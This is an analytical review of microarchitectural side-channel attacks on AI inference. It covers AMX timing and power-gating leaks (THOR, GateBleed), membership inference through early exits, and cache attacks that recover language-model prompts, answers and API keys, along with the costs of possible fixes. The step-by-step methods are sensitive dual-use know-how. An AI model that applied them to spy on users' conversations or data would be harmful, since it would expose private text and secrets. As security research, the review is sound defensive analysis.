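bits. With one weight in ten equal to zero, H is 0.47, and the 64 answers together carry about 30 bits. Exact zeros are rare in many trained networks, unless developers have removed unimportant weights or rounded small ones down to save space.

A map of the zeros is also far from a copy of the model, since it doesn't include the size or sign of the nonzero weights. Dizani and colleagues suggest that the map might reveal patterns in the training data or help an attacker design inputs that cause the model to produce wrong outputs, but they did not demonstrate either.

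They ran all their tests on the Xeon Gold 5420+, a chip from the first generation with AMX, and did not test later generations. The attack worked in every configuration of power settings, prefetchers and firmware they tried. Intel's *Architecture Instruction Set Extensions Programming Reference* lists new AMX features alongside its future Diamond Rapids processors, and *Intel and AMD's new ACE CPU extensions* (Ferreira, 2026) reports on a matrix design from both companies. Nobody has yet shown whether zeros affect timing on any of these newer designs.

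In a second paper on the same chip, *Exploiting Intel AMX Power Gating* (Kalyanapu, Dizani and colleagues, 2025), largely the same group described the effect of zeros as "slight". They saw it only when AMX was in deep sleep, and it disappeared as the unit warmed up. They concluded that data values do not cause the much larger waking delays, which a different attack exploits.

### Is THOR one of the last channels left?

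Dizani and colleagues conclude that THOR is "one of the few viable microarchitectural attack methods available to low-privilege attackers". They compare it with PLATYPUS, Hertzbleed and Collide+Power. Hertzbleed leaks 10.5 bits an hour and Collide+Power leaks 4.82. They count PLATYPUS as patched, and also Collide+Power, because it builds on MDS and Meltdown.

THOR's advantage over these three is in one respect larger than the paper suggests, because Collide+Power needed RAPL to reach that rate and is far slower for an ordinary user. However, the MDS patches do not remove Collide+Power's signal. The speeds also measure different things, since the other attacks recover keys or other data, while THOR's bits only indicate whether a weight is zero.

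All three attacks exploit power consumption, so the comparison omits most of the field, and the largest omission is cache attacks. Dizani and colleagues exclude these by assuming that the victim either has cache defences or shares no cache with the attacker. But the defences they cite include DAWG and InvisiSpec, which are research designs and not standard features of Xeons. InvisiSpec hides only the traces of transient execution, so Flush+Reload could still detect a program's ordinary reads. Gao and colleagues used Flush+Reload against several language models, including one with roughly 9 billion parameters (weights and other learned numbers).

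The paper also criticizes an earlier cache attack on neural networks for depending on particular software libraries and on sharing hardware with the victim. THOR has similar requirements, since the attacker's code has to run on the victim's server and the model has to use AMX.

The comparison also gives no speeds for transient execution attacks, which patches have not ended. In 2026 Daniël Trujillo and Mengjia Yan of MIT published TONTOU, which bypasses some of the defences against the second variant of Spectre. The kernel clears or isolates the branch predictor before running sensitive code, but a brief gap remains before the processor uses the predictor. An ordinary program can time an interrupt to land in that gap and mislead the predictor again.

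TONTOU read kernel memory on an AMD Zen 2 system at 5.47 bytes a second with 92 per cent accuracy, according to SC Media's *Researchers bypass Spectre v2 mitigations*. That is about 158,000 bits an hour, some 2,000 times THOR's rate, and the attacker obtains the data itself. Digital Trends' *MIT researchers found a new Spectre attack* reports that AMD released a Linux patch, while Intel plans no further mitigation because it considers the attack too dependent on particular conditions. Dizani and colleagues could not have included TONTOU, which appeared after THOR, but it shows that they were too quick to treat patched machines as nearly free of other attacks.

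Their conclusion holds in a narrower form, which is that THOR is one of the few demonstrated ways for an ordinary user to learn something about a model's weights without relying on a shared cache, energy readings or transient execution.

### Deeper networks

Dizani and colleagues reported THOR to Intel in May 2024, and Intel confirmed their findings. No outside group appears to have published a replication, and nobody appears to have used the method to find zero weights in a network with more than one layer. Extra layers make this harder because each one receives its input from the layer before, so the attacker can't choose where the zeros in that input fall. The reply time also combines the effects of all the layers.

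The closest follow-up, by largely the same group, targets a different secret. *FeatureBleed* (Asher, Dizani and colleagues, 2026) uses reply times to infer private facts that a service adds to a query before passing it to a model. For example, a client might send only a patient's identifier, and the hospital's system would look up a diagnosis that the client never sees. Many networks turn negative intermediate results into zeros, so different diagnoses can produce different numbers of zeros and therefore different running times. The idea is older than AMX. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey, describes an earlier attack that predicted a network's classifications from the time the network saved by skipping multiplications by zero.

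The attacker is a remote customer who runs no program on the server and only times replies to their own queries. The timing differences between classes were typically 20,000 to 30,000 cycles. Kalyanapu and colleagues measured random variation of about 30,000 cycles across a single network connection on their own production network, so one reply would reveal little on that network. Averaging 100 replies would cut the variation to about 3,000 cycles if the errors are independent.

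On hospital records from Texas, the attack identified which of ten surgical procedures a patient had undergone with 61 per cent accuracy on AMX and 70 per cent on an NVIDIA A100 GPU. Accuracy was 99 per cent for caesarean sections but 24 per cent for operations on blood vessels. Besides the timing, the classifier received the patient's non-sensitive details and the model's answer. Asher and colleagues compare their results with random guessing, not with a classifier given the same information without the timing, so it is unclear how much the timing contributed to the accuracy.

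The researchers also tested fully connected networks with 336 to about 1.05 million parameters. Accuracy rose from 50 per cent for the smallest, which looks like chance in a two-way test, to 99 per cent for the largest. It did not always rise with size, although the paper says that a larger model consistently strengthens the attack. A network with 264,704 parameters gave 62 per cent, slightly less than a network a quarter of its size. Among networks of equal width, accuracy peaked at 70 per cent with five layers and fell to 68 per cent with seven. The evidence therefore covers networks of several layers, but none near the size of a modern language model, and it concerns inputs, not weights.

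The study also doesn't establish why zeros save time. Asher and colleagues measured 12 nanojoules for an AMX operation on zeros and 15 for one on large values, and they take this as confirmation that the hardware skips zeros. But zeros also cause less electrical switching, so they would use less energy even in a circuit that skips nothing. The attack had almost the same accuracy on AVX, the core's older vector instructions, as on AMX, so the leak may not be specific to the matrix unit.

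Intel and NVIDIA confirmed these findings but said they could not guarantee privacy against such attacks, and recommended software defences. Intel's *Data Operand Independent Timing Instruction Set Architecture (ISA) Guidance* (2022) lists instructions whose timing does not depend on the data they process, provided that a special mode is on in newer chips. The data may affect the timing of any other instruction. The guidance is for constant-time encryption software, whereas developers of AI libraries usually put speed first.

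A service can still hide the timing differences from its customers. Dizani and colleagues suggest adding random delays to replies or limiting the number of queries, but both mainly slow the attack, since a patient attacker can average out random delays. They also propose keeping AMX warm, which uses more power. Asher and colleagues propose holding every reply until the longest possible processing time has passed, so all replies take equally long. On the Texas records, this increased the average response time by 7.24 per cent.

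## Can a matrix unit waking from idle reveal what a model did with an input?

An AMX unit takes longer to do its first multiplication after being idle. A program on the same core can use that delay to tell whether a model has just used the unit. In *GATEBLEED*, Kalyanapu and colleagues used the delay to find out which of two sub-networks a small model had chosen for an input and whether a model had stopped its calculation early. They could also tell, with 81 per cent accuracy, whether an input was in a model's training data.

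GateBleed depends only on how long ago the last multiplication happened, unlike THOR, which depends on the numbers being multiplied. The attacker needs no administrator rights, and none of the patches described so far removes the delay. However, the tested models were all small, and the researchers built them so that some inputs needed far more matrix work than others.

### Why an idle unit is slow

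AMX saves electricity by switching off in stages when idle, which is called power gating. Kalyanapu and colleagues timed a single multiplication instruction after pauses of different lengths and found five distinct durations: about 50 cycles when the unit was warm, and 600, 6,000, 9,000 or 20,000 cycles after progressively longer pauses. On their test machine, whose cycle counter ticks every half a nanosecond, the longest delay was about 10 microseconds. In an earlier letter on the same effect, they allowed about 20 milliseconds for the unit to reach its coldest stage. A single multiplication makes it warm again.

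The most direct evidence for power gating is that the processor's power consumption fell in steps as the pauses grew longer, from 142.08 watts with the units warm to 138.49 watts with them at their coldest. The rest of the evidence comes from ruling out other explanations, which also shows which existing protections fail.

| Suspected cause | Test and result | Protection that fails |
|---|---|---|
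| Frequency scaling | With Turbo Boost off, the stages did not change. With the clock fixed at 800 MHz, a gap of 9,000 cycles remained. | Fixing the frequency, which blocks Hertzbleed |
| Power limit | All five stages appeared at every limit from 126 to 454 watts. | Changing the power limit |
| Sleep states of the core | The stages remained when the researchers turned these states off. | Disabling sleep states, which blocks an earlier attack called IdleLeak |
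| SMT | The researchers concluded that threads do not share the unit, so competition between threads is not the cause. | Disabling SMT |
| Operand values | Different numbers produced the same five stages. | Hiding or randomising the data |
| Prefetching | The delays affected an instruction that does not access memory, and they remained with all prefetchers off. | Flushing or partitioning caches |

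Many other attacks need two threads to run on a core at once, so disabling SMT stops them. In this attack, the attacker and the model can take turns on the core, so neither disabling SMT nor core scheduling prevents it. Clearing the processor's buffers or branch predictor does not change the matrix unit's power state. The attack also needs no energy readings, so the restrictions on RAPL don't affect it.

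C1E is a sleep state that lowers the core's voltage while the core is idle. When it was on and the test program slept between measurements, the 20,000-cycle delay disappeared, leaving delays of about 3,000 and 9,000 cycles. When the program kept the core busy with other instructions, all five stages came back whatever the settings. An attacker can therefore recover the missing stages by keeping the core busy while waiting.

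### Reading a model's choice of expert

Kalyanapu and colleagues describe the attacker most clearly in a 2026 article that revisits the work. The attacker is an ordinary process that runs on the same core as the model and can send it queries. It doesn't need to see the model's answers or confidence scores, or share memory with the model. In the membership attack, the attacker submits a record it already has and observes how the model processes it. This reveals something about the model's training data. The researchers did not use the attack to learn about another customer's prompt.

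While the model works on the query, the operating system switches the core back and forth between the two programs. On each of its turns, the attacker times one multiplication of its own, which is fast if the model used AMX during its last turn and slow if it did not. This multiplication also warms the unit, so the attacker has to let it cool before the next reading.

Suppose a model can send an input to either a 24-layer expert or a 12-layer one, and pads the shorter calculation with instructions that do nothing so that both take equally long. An attacker who takes 12 readings during each calculation might get 12 fast readings from the deeper expert, and six fast and six slow from the shallower one. With experts of 24 and 22 layers, only one reading would differ, and noise can easily hide that difference.

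Kalyanapu and colleagues built a model with two experts of equal width, one with 24 layers and the other with between 10 and 22, depending on the test. They trained the model on 784 English sentences and tested it on 300 others. Based on the published dimensions, the 24-layer expert has roughly 9 million weights, excluding its embedding table.

| Difference in depth | Accuracy | True positives | False positives |
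|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers or more | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 7 layers | 98% | 98% | 2% |
| 6 layers | 96% | 95% | 3% |
| 5 layers | 90% | 86% | 6% |
| 4 layers | 82% | 74% | 10% |
| 3 layers | 69% | 62% | 25% |
| 2 layers | 46% | 40% | 48% |

When the experts differed by two layers, the attack was slightly less accurate than a coin toss. The attack detects how long the model keeps using AMX, so it can identify the expert only if the experts' AMX times differ enough.

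### Why stopping early gives away training data

To save time, some networks make a provisional prediction after a few layers and skip the remaining layers if their confidence exceeds a threshold. Training adjusts a model's weights to fit its training examples, so the model tends to be more confident about those examples than about new ones. Training examples are therefore more likely to cause an early exit, which leaves the matrix unit idle.

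A remote user might notice that a model exited early because the reply arrives sooner. The usual defence is to pad the shorter path until both take the same time. But if the padding uses instructions that do nothing, the matrix unit goes idle while they run, and a program on the same core can detect this.

Kalyanapu and colleagues tested the idea on a six-layer network that recognises handwritten digits and can stop after its second layer. An early exit and a full run took essentially the same time. The attack correctly identified which had occurred in 99.72 per cent of 20,000 trials, and it misclassified 0.54 per cent of full runs as early exits. The researchers classified each reading using a threshold halfway between the average readings for early exits and full runs. A real attacker would first have to estimate those averages without knowing which path the model took.

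Accuracy again rose with the number of layers the model skipped. The area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing, was 1 when the exit skipped four layers, above 0.997 for three and 0.85 for two.

The main membership test used a 24-layer language model that could stop after the twelfth layer. The attack detected early exits with 100 per cent accuracy but identified training examples with only 81 per cent accuracy. It recognised 78 per cent of the training sentences and wrongly flagged 16 per cent of the others. Since the attack detected every exit correctly, these errors must have occurred because some training sentences did not cause an early exit and some new ones did. Better timing would not have corrected them. On another model, the attack's accuracy would depend on how well early exits separate training data from new data.

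How much a positive result means also depends on how common training examples are among the records an attacker tests. If p is their share, the proportion of flagged records that really were in the training set is

0.78p / (0.78p + 0.16(1 − p)).

If half the records tested were in the training set, 83 per cent of the flags would be correct, but if only one in a hundred were, that share would fall below 5 per cent. Kalyanapu and colleagues suggest that membership inference could expose the use of private medical scans or support a copyright claim. A single result would be weak evidence for either purpose because the false positive rate is 16 per cent.

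The 2026 article is less consistent about these results. It attributes the 81 per cent to the model with two experts instead of the early-exit model. Its results table labels the test "Billion-param LLM", but the published dimensions give a model about a hundred times smaller. The article also reports 99 per cent accuracy in identifying training examples for the digit network, but the table gives only the accuracy for detecting exits. These accuracies can be very different, because a network that reads digits well also classifies most unseen digits with high confidence.

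### How far the results reach

The expert test has little bearing on Mixtral, the model it was meant to imitate. Each layer of Mixtral has eight experts of the same size, and each token passes through two of them. The matrix unit does the same amount of work for any two experts, so counting fast readings would not show which two processed the token. But in the test, each expert was a whole stack of layers, and one was up to 14 layers deeper than the other.

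Kalyanapu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that their design mirrors "Mixtral's expert asymmetry". In 2026 they explained that the asymmetry was deliberate, that training examples went disproportionately to the smaller expert, and that this reproduced an imbalance reported in commercial models. But that kind of imbalance is in how often a model chooses each expert, not how deep the experts are. Kalyanapu and colleagues describe their accuracies as upper bounds for their own routing method and noise level. The attack would be more relevant to newer designs they cite, in which experts differ in size or the number of active experts varies by token.

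The small training set probably helped the membership attack. A model with millions of weights can come close to memorising 784 sentences, which makes it unusually confident about them. A large language model trains on far more text and sees much of it only once or a few times, so its confidence should differ less between text it trained on and other text. None of the published tests used a large language model.

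A busy service would also be a harder target. Many services process several customers' requests together, so if one finished early, the others would probably keep the unit from going idle. The attacker's program must also run on the same core between pieces of the model's work, and a later section discusses how easily an outsider can arrange that.

The researchers listed 20 places in the widely used libraries mentioned earlier where a decision determines whether a matrix multiplication runs. Some of these decisions are about which expert to use or whether to exit early, and others depend on the state of the software. For example, a language model may store its intermediate results for a prompt and reuse them if the same text appears again. This skips some matrix multiplications, so an idle unit might reveal that the model had seen the text before. In ggml, a library for running models, AMX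 runs only if the batch size is not one, so its use could reveal something about the batch size.

These are places where a leak could occur, and the 2026 article calls such code "necessary, not sufficient" for an attack. Kalyanapu and colleagues write that they built demonstrations based on several of the libraries, but the results they report come from their own small models. They released code so that others could check the work, and their project website lists seven results to reproduce with it. The list includes both membership attacks but not the expert-choice experiment. In NC State's announcement, *Hardware Vulnerability Allows Attackers to Hack AI Training Data*, the senior researcher, Samira Mirbagher Ajorpaz, describes the work as a proof of concept.

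### Attacks over a network and with coarse clocks

The same delay can carry data out of a Spectre attack. In this version, the attacker runs nothing on the server and only sends it requests:

1. The attacker sends ordinary requests that train the processor to expect a safety check to succeed, then waits about 20 milliseconds for the AMX unit to cool.
2. The attacker sends a request that should fail the check. Before the processor notices, it reads a secret bit and starts an AMX instruction only if the bit is 1.
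3. The attacker sends a normal request that uses AMX and times the reply. A quicker reply means that the unit was already warm, so the bit was 1.

With about 500 repetitions per bit, the attack read memory over a busy university network at 0.07 bits a second, or about one bit every 15 seconds. A 128-bit key would take about half an hour. NetSpectre, which failed on this network, works in a similar way but uses the core's vector unit, which takes only about 150 cycles longer when cold. It is unclear how much faster the new attack is, because the letter and the conference paper use different rates for NetSpectre. The new attack is 350 times faster than the letter's rate of 0.0002 bits a second and 70,000 times faster than the conference paper's rate of 0.000001.

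The attack works only if the server's own software contains a Spectre flaw that leads to an AMX instruction. The researchers assumed such a flaw for their test and wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet found one in real software.

Power gating can also make a very short delay visible to a coarse clock. The attacker arranges for a multiplication to run just before the unit would drop to a colder stage. If a slow memory read delays the multiplication by 200 cycles, the unit drops first, and the multiplication takes about 11,000 cycles longer. That is about 5.5 microseconds, long enough to show up on a browser clock that ticks every 5 microseconds. But browsers do not currently let web pages use AMX, so websites cannot yet attack their visitors this way.

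Three experimental detectors that look for attacks in the processor's activity counters caught GateBleed only 6 to 10 per cent of the time, even after retraining on examples of it, compared with 63 to 100 per cent for the other attacks tested. Most attacks repeatedly flush caches or cause errors, while a GateBleed attacker spends most of the time waiting.

### What the remedies cost

Any remedy has to stop the matrix unit's power state from depending on what the model did. Kalyanapu and colleagues measured the overhead of holding the unit in one state or resetting it whenever the core switches programs.

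| Remedy | Extra power | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Always warm | Up to 12% | None |
| Always at the first power-saving stage | 8.1% | 2.5% |
| Always at the second stage | 5% | 11.1% |
| Always at the coldest stage | None | 35% |
| Reset at each switch, fewer than 10 switches a second | Under 2% | Under 2% |
| Reset at each switch, nearly 1,000 a second | 11.6% | 30% |

Keeping the unit warm can make programs faster, because they never have to wait for it to wake. According to the letter, using AMX about 6 per cent of the time was enough to keep it warm.

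The researchers recommend the reset because a unit that is always cold when the attacker's turn begins reveals nothing about the model. The reset would increase power use by 2 to 9 per cent at 10 to 500 switches a second, the range they consider typical. It would not stop the remote Spectre attack or the trick with coarse clocks, because neither depends on a switch between programs. It is unclear whether an operating system can perform the reset on its own. The 2025 paper suggests using TILERELEASE, an existing AMX instruction, or something similar, but the 2026 article says that software alone cannot control the unit's power stages.

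Developers could instead pad the shorter path with dummy AMX multiplications rather than empty instructions. A compiler could add these only where a model selects an expert or checks whether to stop. Running every expert and discarding the unwanted results would be much slower. A model that normally uses two of its 16 experts could take up to eight times as long.

As with THOR, hiding or rounding the model's confidence scores doesn't help. Kalyanapu and colleagues also list differential privacy among the defences that fail, but this is wrong for its standard use in training. There, developers add noise during training to limit how much any single record can affect the weights. An early exit depends on those weights, so the limit also applies to what an attacker can learn from the exit. Leaving aside a small error term, it requires

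true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate,

where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. If ε is 1, an attack with 16 per cent false positives can identify at most about 43 per cent of the training examples, compared with the 78 per cent in the test. This kind of training usually makes a model less accurate, and the researchers report no test on a model trained this way. Their objection does hold for noise that developers add only to the model's answers.

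### Lenovo's update and Intel's response

The researchers reported their findings to Intel in stages between May 2023 and May 2024. In June 2024, Lenovo released firmware version 3.20 for the type of server they had used. According to their letter, the update reduced the problem "inadvertently". CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists the same firmware build as the fix for a flaw on a related Lenovo server. That flaw also affects Lenovo models with AMD processors, which have no AMX, so it cannot be the same problem.

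In their conference slides, Kalyanapu and colleagues explain that the update removes the two coldest stages. This stops the remote Spectre attack, because network delays hide the shorter timing differences that remain. A program on the same core can still distinguish 50 cycles from 600 or 6,000. The researchers say the attacks on AI models still work, but they give no accuracy figures for an updated machine.

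According to the slides, version 9.5 of Red Hat Enterprise Linux also removes the two coldest stages, and according to the project website, later Linux kernels show fewer stages in general. This is hard to reconcile with the 2026 article's statement about software, and with Mirbagher Ajorpaz's view that an effective fix requires new hardware, which takes years to reach users. Ordinary updates have already removed the longest delays, though not the whole leak. An administrator has to measure a particular server to find out what remains, because it depends on both the firmware and the operating system.

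Intel confirmed the findings and investigated them. Rosario Cammarota, a co-author of the paper, worked at Intel Labs, which also helped fund the research. But GateBleed does not appear in Intel's security bulletins, the newest of which dates from April 2026. It is also absent from *Submitted Research*, Intel's list of outside findings that it considers to need no further mitigation. Intel's *Breaking the Root of Trust*, a review of hardware flaws from 2023 to 2025, describes side channels in general as "frequently impractical in real world threat models".

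All the detailed measurements come from one processor model, the same Xeon Gold 5420+ as in the THOR tests. According to the project website, any processor with AMX should work, and preliminary tests found similar power gating on NVIDIA's A100 GPU. Kalyanapu and colleagues have not published a GateBleed attack on a model running on that GPU. The attack on hospital records described earlier worked on an A100, but it exploited the effect of zeros on running time rather than power gating.

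## Can another program on the same machine read what a language model writes?

An ordinary program can often work out what a language model on the same computer is writing, and under some conditions it can recover nearly every word. The AMX attacks could not do this, but other steps in running a model read different memory for different tokens. Those reads leave traces in the processor's caches, and the standard patches do not remove those traces.

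### From network designs to text

Early cache attacks on neural networks targeted the architecture, meaning the number, type and size of a network's layers. Developers often keep the architecture secret because finding a good one takes many rounds of training. Many attacks on a model's weights or training data assume the attacker already knows the architecture.

*Cache Telepathy* (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, 2018) recovered the architectures of neural networks by counting the blocks into which mathematical libraries such as OpenBLAS split large matrices so that each block fits in the cache. The block size is public, so an attacker can use the count to work out the dimensions of the matrix, and from those the dimensions of the layer. In a convolutional layer, which slides small square filters over an image, one of the matrices has D × R² rows, where D is the number of channels from the previous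 layer and R is the width of the filter. If the attacker finds that the matrix has 576 rows and already knows that D is 64, R² must be 9, so the filters are three pixels wide.

The attacker was an ordinary process on the same processor chip as the victim and used Prime+Probe or Flush+Reload. For VGG, an image-recognition network, the attack reduced the number of possible architectures from more than 10³⁵ to 16.

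*DeepCache* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) attacks networks that a compiler has turned into standalone programs. These programs do not call a shared library, so the attacker cannot count blocks in one. But the compiler arranges each layer's loops to suit the cache, which gives each kind of layer a recognisable pattern of memory use. The attacker records this pattern with Prime+Probe and compares it with patterns from known networks.

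The tests covered VGG16, which has about 138 million parameters, and ResNet18, which has about 12 million, each compiled separately with two compilers. Through the shared L3 cache, the attack identified every layer and setting in three of the four tests. In the fourth, it identified 95 per cent of the layer types and 93 per cent of the settings. It was less accurate through the smaller L1 cache. One compiler produced a loop that read twice as many lines as the L1 cache holds, so every set looked busy and the pattern disappeared.

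Both attacks reveal a network's architecture, which is already public for open models, but not its weights or the data it is processing. To read text, an attacker needs to observe a step that accesses different memory for each token.

### One lookup for every token

Weiss and colleagues found such a step in the table lookup that turns each output token back into text. Each entry in the table has its own place in memory, so the location of the read reveals something about the token. The spy program runs on the other SMT thread of the core that does the lookup, and the attack has four steps:

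1. The spy detects that a lookup is about to happen. The tokenizer's code sits in a library file that other programs can also load, so the spy can use Flush+Reload on the lookup routine. In a test with 1.2 million simulated lookups, it caught 97.66 per cent and raised no false alarms.
2. The spy observes the L1 cache. It does not share the table with the victim, so it has to use Prime+Probe here. It times all 64 sets of the cache, which gives 64 numbers for each token. Because it measures only around a lookup, it avoids much of the noise from other activity.
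3. The attacker groups similar traces. A single trace is too ambiguous to identify a token, and a classifier trained to do so was right less than 1 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore sorted the tokens into 64 groups with similar traces and gave each group a symbol. About 75 per cent of new traces ended up in the correct group.
4. A language model turns the symbols into text. The researchers trained Flan-T5-XL to translate 32 symbols at a time, using the text it had already recovered as context.

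A small example shows how context makes up for the ambiguous traces. Suppose each table entry takes 32 bytes, and the table starts at the beginning of a 4,096-byte page of memory. The L1 cache has 64 sets with lines of 64 bytes, so the set that a token touches is

set = ⌊((32 × token number) mod 4096) / 64⌋.

Six made-up tokens then share three sets:

| Token | Number | Cache set |
|---|---|---|
| take | 300 | 22 |
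| river | 428 | 22 |
| two | 1000 | 52 |
| ten | 1001 | 52 |
| pills | 2070 | 11 |
| whales | 5014 | 11 |

If the spy sees sets 22, 52 and 11 in that order, the model may have written any of eight phrases. Six of them are nonsense, such as "river two whales". The other two are "take two pills" and "take ten pills", and the spy cannot tell from the cache which one was written. If the spy uses a language model to guess, it will choose the more common phrase, which may give the wrong dose.

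In practice, far more tokens collide. If tokens were spread evenly over 64 sets, each set would hold 500 of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary of Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, or 2,000 of Llama-3's 128,000. Knowing a token's set gives at most log₂ 64 = 6 bits, but identifying the token takes about 15 bits with the smaller vocabulary and 17 with the larger. The language model has to infer the rest from context, which is often enough for a common phrase but gives few clues to a name, a number or a password.

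### How much text comes back

Weiss and colleagues tested Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) and a Llama-3 model on a laptop and a desktop with Intel processors. They used the two tokenizer libraries behind most software for running models locally. The texts were general conversations (UltraChat), medical advice (ChatDoctor) and computer programs (Code-Alpaca). Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, judged whether each recovered text matched the original. The ranges below cover the four combinations of machine and library.

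| Texts | Victim model | Success, first 32 tokens | Success, full answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| General conversation | Phi-3-mini | 55–62% | 84–87% |
| General conversation | Llama-3 | 26–45% | 57–75% |
| Medical advice | Phi-3-mini | 64–85% | 90–93% |
| Medical advice | Llama-3 | 34–52% | 60–81% |
| Programs | Phi-3-mini | 85–90% | 88–96% |
| Programs | Llama-3 | 50–82% | 49–87% |

Success was defined loosely. For general conversation, the judge was instructed to accept even a partial match in topic, intent, structure, style or key points. It accepted a recovered passage about cyanobacteria and fungi when the original was about fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome. In another accepted answer, Yale had become Ohio State. Recovered programs kept their general structure but had different prices, product names and database passwords. Full answers scored higher than opening segments in all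 but one test, probably because a longer text contains more clues to its topic.

Exact recovery was much rarer. The attack reproduced word for word up to 18 per cent of opening segments in general conversation and up to 36 per cent in medical advice, but never more than 1 per cent of full answers. It is therefore much more likely to reveal a user's general subject than the details.

The cache traces contributed to these results. When the researchers gave every token the same symbol, success on general conversation fell almost to zero, so the language model was not just guessing. They report no such check for the medical texts, where guessing might work better because many answers share the same greeting and stock phrases.

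Most of the scores also come from traces that the researchers recorded separately for each token, then joined to match existing texts. These traces contain real measurement noise, but the spy program was not monitoring a live conversation.

In a live test, the researchers attacked OpenClaw, a popular open-source AI agent, while it ran Phi-3-mini and answered prompts from a set of 25,000. They recovered the gist of 30 per cent of opening segments, about half the 62 per cent in the matching test with assembled traces. They did not report results for full answers. The live test is the best available guide to what an attacker could achieve in practice.

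Newer processors may be harder to attack. On a 13th-generation Core i9 laptop chip, the attack's success rate on opening segments was 38 per cent for Phi-3-mini and 32 per cent for Llama-3, even with assembled traces. Weiss and colleagues attribute the drop to prefetching. They did not test AMD processors.

The number of weights in the model should matter little, because the table has one entry per token in the vocabulary. Llama-3's lower scores fit this explanation, since its vocabulary is four times as large as Phi-3-mini's.

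### What the spy needs

The spy has to share a core with the tokenizer during the lookup. An ordinary program can find out which core the victim is using and request to run on that core's other thread. On Intel's hybrid chips, from the 12th generation on, only the fast cores have a second thread, so the spy misses any lookup on a slow core. Disabling SMT stops the attack, and core scheduling, if an administrator has set it up, should stop most of it.

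Both programs must also use the same copy of the tokenizer library. A malicious desktop application or editor plug-in could therefore carry out this attack. A cloud tenant normally shares no files with the victim, so it would not get the signal that a lookup is about to happen.

Before it can read anyone else's text, the spy program has to learn which tokens produce which traces, so it sends its own prompts to the model and records the traces of answers it can see. Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, accepts prompts from any program on the computer by default. Learning from 250 prompts that asked the model to repeat lists of tokens took about six minutes and gave a success rate above 55 per cent. Learning from about 7,650 ordinary-looking prompts took three hours and gave a success rate of 53 per cent.

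The results apply only to that running copy of the model, because the table's layout in memory can change at each restart. Training on a professional GPU took up to six hours for the model that translates opening segments and up to four days for the one that translates the rest. An attacker would probably record a victim's traces first and decode them later.

### Watching the tokens go in

Gao and colleagues' Flush+Reload attack on the embedding table identifies individual tokens directly, without any of this preparation, and the spy can run on any core. Because the model feeds each answer token back into itself, the attack exposes answers as well as prompts.

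The remaining problem was noise. A model writes at a steady pace, so real tokens arrive at regular intervals, while false readings arrive at random. Gao and colleagues trained a language model on simulated traces with these properties to remove false tokens and fill gaps. Across five victim models with roughly 3 to 10 billion parameters, the recovered answers were on average 94.8 per cent similar to the originals, character by character.

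Prompts were harder to recover because the trace does not preserve the order of their tokens. Twelve different tokens can appear in 479 million orders, and 200 in about 10³⁷⁵. The attack relies on the recovered answer to restore the order, since answers tend to repeat parts of the question. Recovered prompts had an average similarity of 82.7 per cent to the originals, but this fell to about a third for prompts of about 200 tokens.

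The answer alone also reveals most of a prompt's meaning. Gao and colleagues counted a recovered text as a success if its meaning was close enough to the original by an automatic measure, with a threshold based on a survey of 100 people. The attack succeeded on 99.7 per cent of prompts when it used both the answer and the cache trace of the prompt, and on 95.8 per cent when it used the answer alone. The trace mainly added exact words, raising the similarity by character from 55 to 76 per cent.

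This attack recovers far more than the one on the output table, but it works only if the spy shares the model's data and the embedding lookup happens on the CPU. Weiss and colleagues argue that the lookup moves to the GPU when the whole model fits there, as is common. But when Gao and colleagues tested ten popular programs with default settings and a GPU, nine still leaked, and only Hugging Face's Transformers did the lookup on the GPU. Weiss and colleagues report no test of their own, so these measurements are better evidence, although they date from early 2025 and default settings change.

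### API keys and experts

An attack that relies on guessing from context works poorly on a random secret such as an API key, which gives a program access to an online service. *Spill The Beans* (Adiletta and Sunar, 2025) showed that the embedding table can expose such a secret. The attacker also used Flush+Reload on the model's file but watched only selected rows. Watching more rows covers more of the vocabulary, but each round takes longer, and the model's other data may push a row out of the cache before the attacker checks it again. In a test with a small model of 100 million parameters, watching about 200 tokens gave the best balance.

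The attack recovered up to 40 per cent of the tokens in ordinary English in a single attempt. For an API key it recovered 80 to 90 per cent, because such keys consist of digits and a few letters and so use a small part of the vocabulary. Adiletta and Sunar calculated that the 250 most common tokens in random keys cover 86 per cent of a key on average, but cover a whole key only 1.4 per cent of the time. With 1,250 tokens, the chance of covering the whole key rises to 83 per cent, provided the attacker misses none of them. An incomplete key can still be useful. For example, an attacker who knows where five missing hexadecimal digits belong has only about a million possibilities to try (16⁵).

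The model in these tests ran on a GPU, and Adiletta and Sunar suspect that the leak came from a feature that keeps GPU and CPU memory consistent. Weiss and colleagues object that this requires an unusual configuration. The software may simply have done the lookup on the CPU, as did nine of the ten programs that Gao and colleagues examined.

A mixture-of-experts model also leaks through its choice of experts, which depends on the token. *MoEcho* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) attacked DeepSeek-V2 Lite, a model with about 16 billion parameters. The model sends each token to six of 64 experts in each of 26 layers. There are about 75 million ways to choose six experts from 64, so even one layer's choice could in principle distinguish every token in the vocabulary.

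GateBleed could not tell experts of equal size apart, but this attack can, because it observes which expert's memory the model reads or how long each expert works. While the model reads a prompt, an attacker sees only how many tokens went to each expert:

Lᵢ = S(i,1) + S(i,2) + … + S(i,N),

where S(i,t) is 1 if token t went to expert i and 0 otherwise, and N is the number of tokens. Even these totals reveal the topic. Between prompts about the common cold and prompts about haemophilia, 353 of the 1,664 experts had significantly different loads. Between liver cancer and colon cancer, only 85 did. While the model writes, the attacker can see the choices for each token separately.

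Ding and colleagues report 99.8 per cent success in inferring patients' private details from health records and 92.8 per cent in reconstructing answers. The CPU version of the attack requires the attacker to run on the same core as the model and share its software library. The GPU version needs access to the GPU's performance counters. For both, the attacker must first run test prompts and record which experts each one activates.

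| Attack | What the spy observes | What it needs | Best results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Every row of the embedding table | Shared model data; lookup on the CPU | Answers 94.8% similar to the originals |
| Adiletta and Sunar | Selected rows of the embedding table | Shared model data in CPU memory | 80–90% of an API key; 40% of English tokens |
| Ding and colleagues, CPU version | Activity of the experts | Mixture-of-experts model; same core; shared model library; test prompts | 92.8% success for answers, CPU and GPU versions together |
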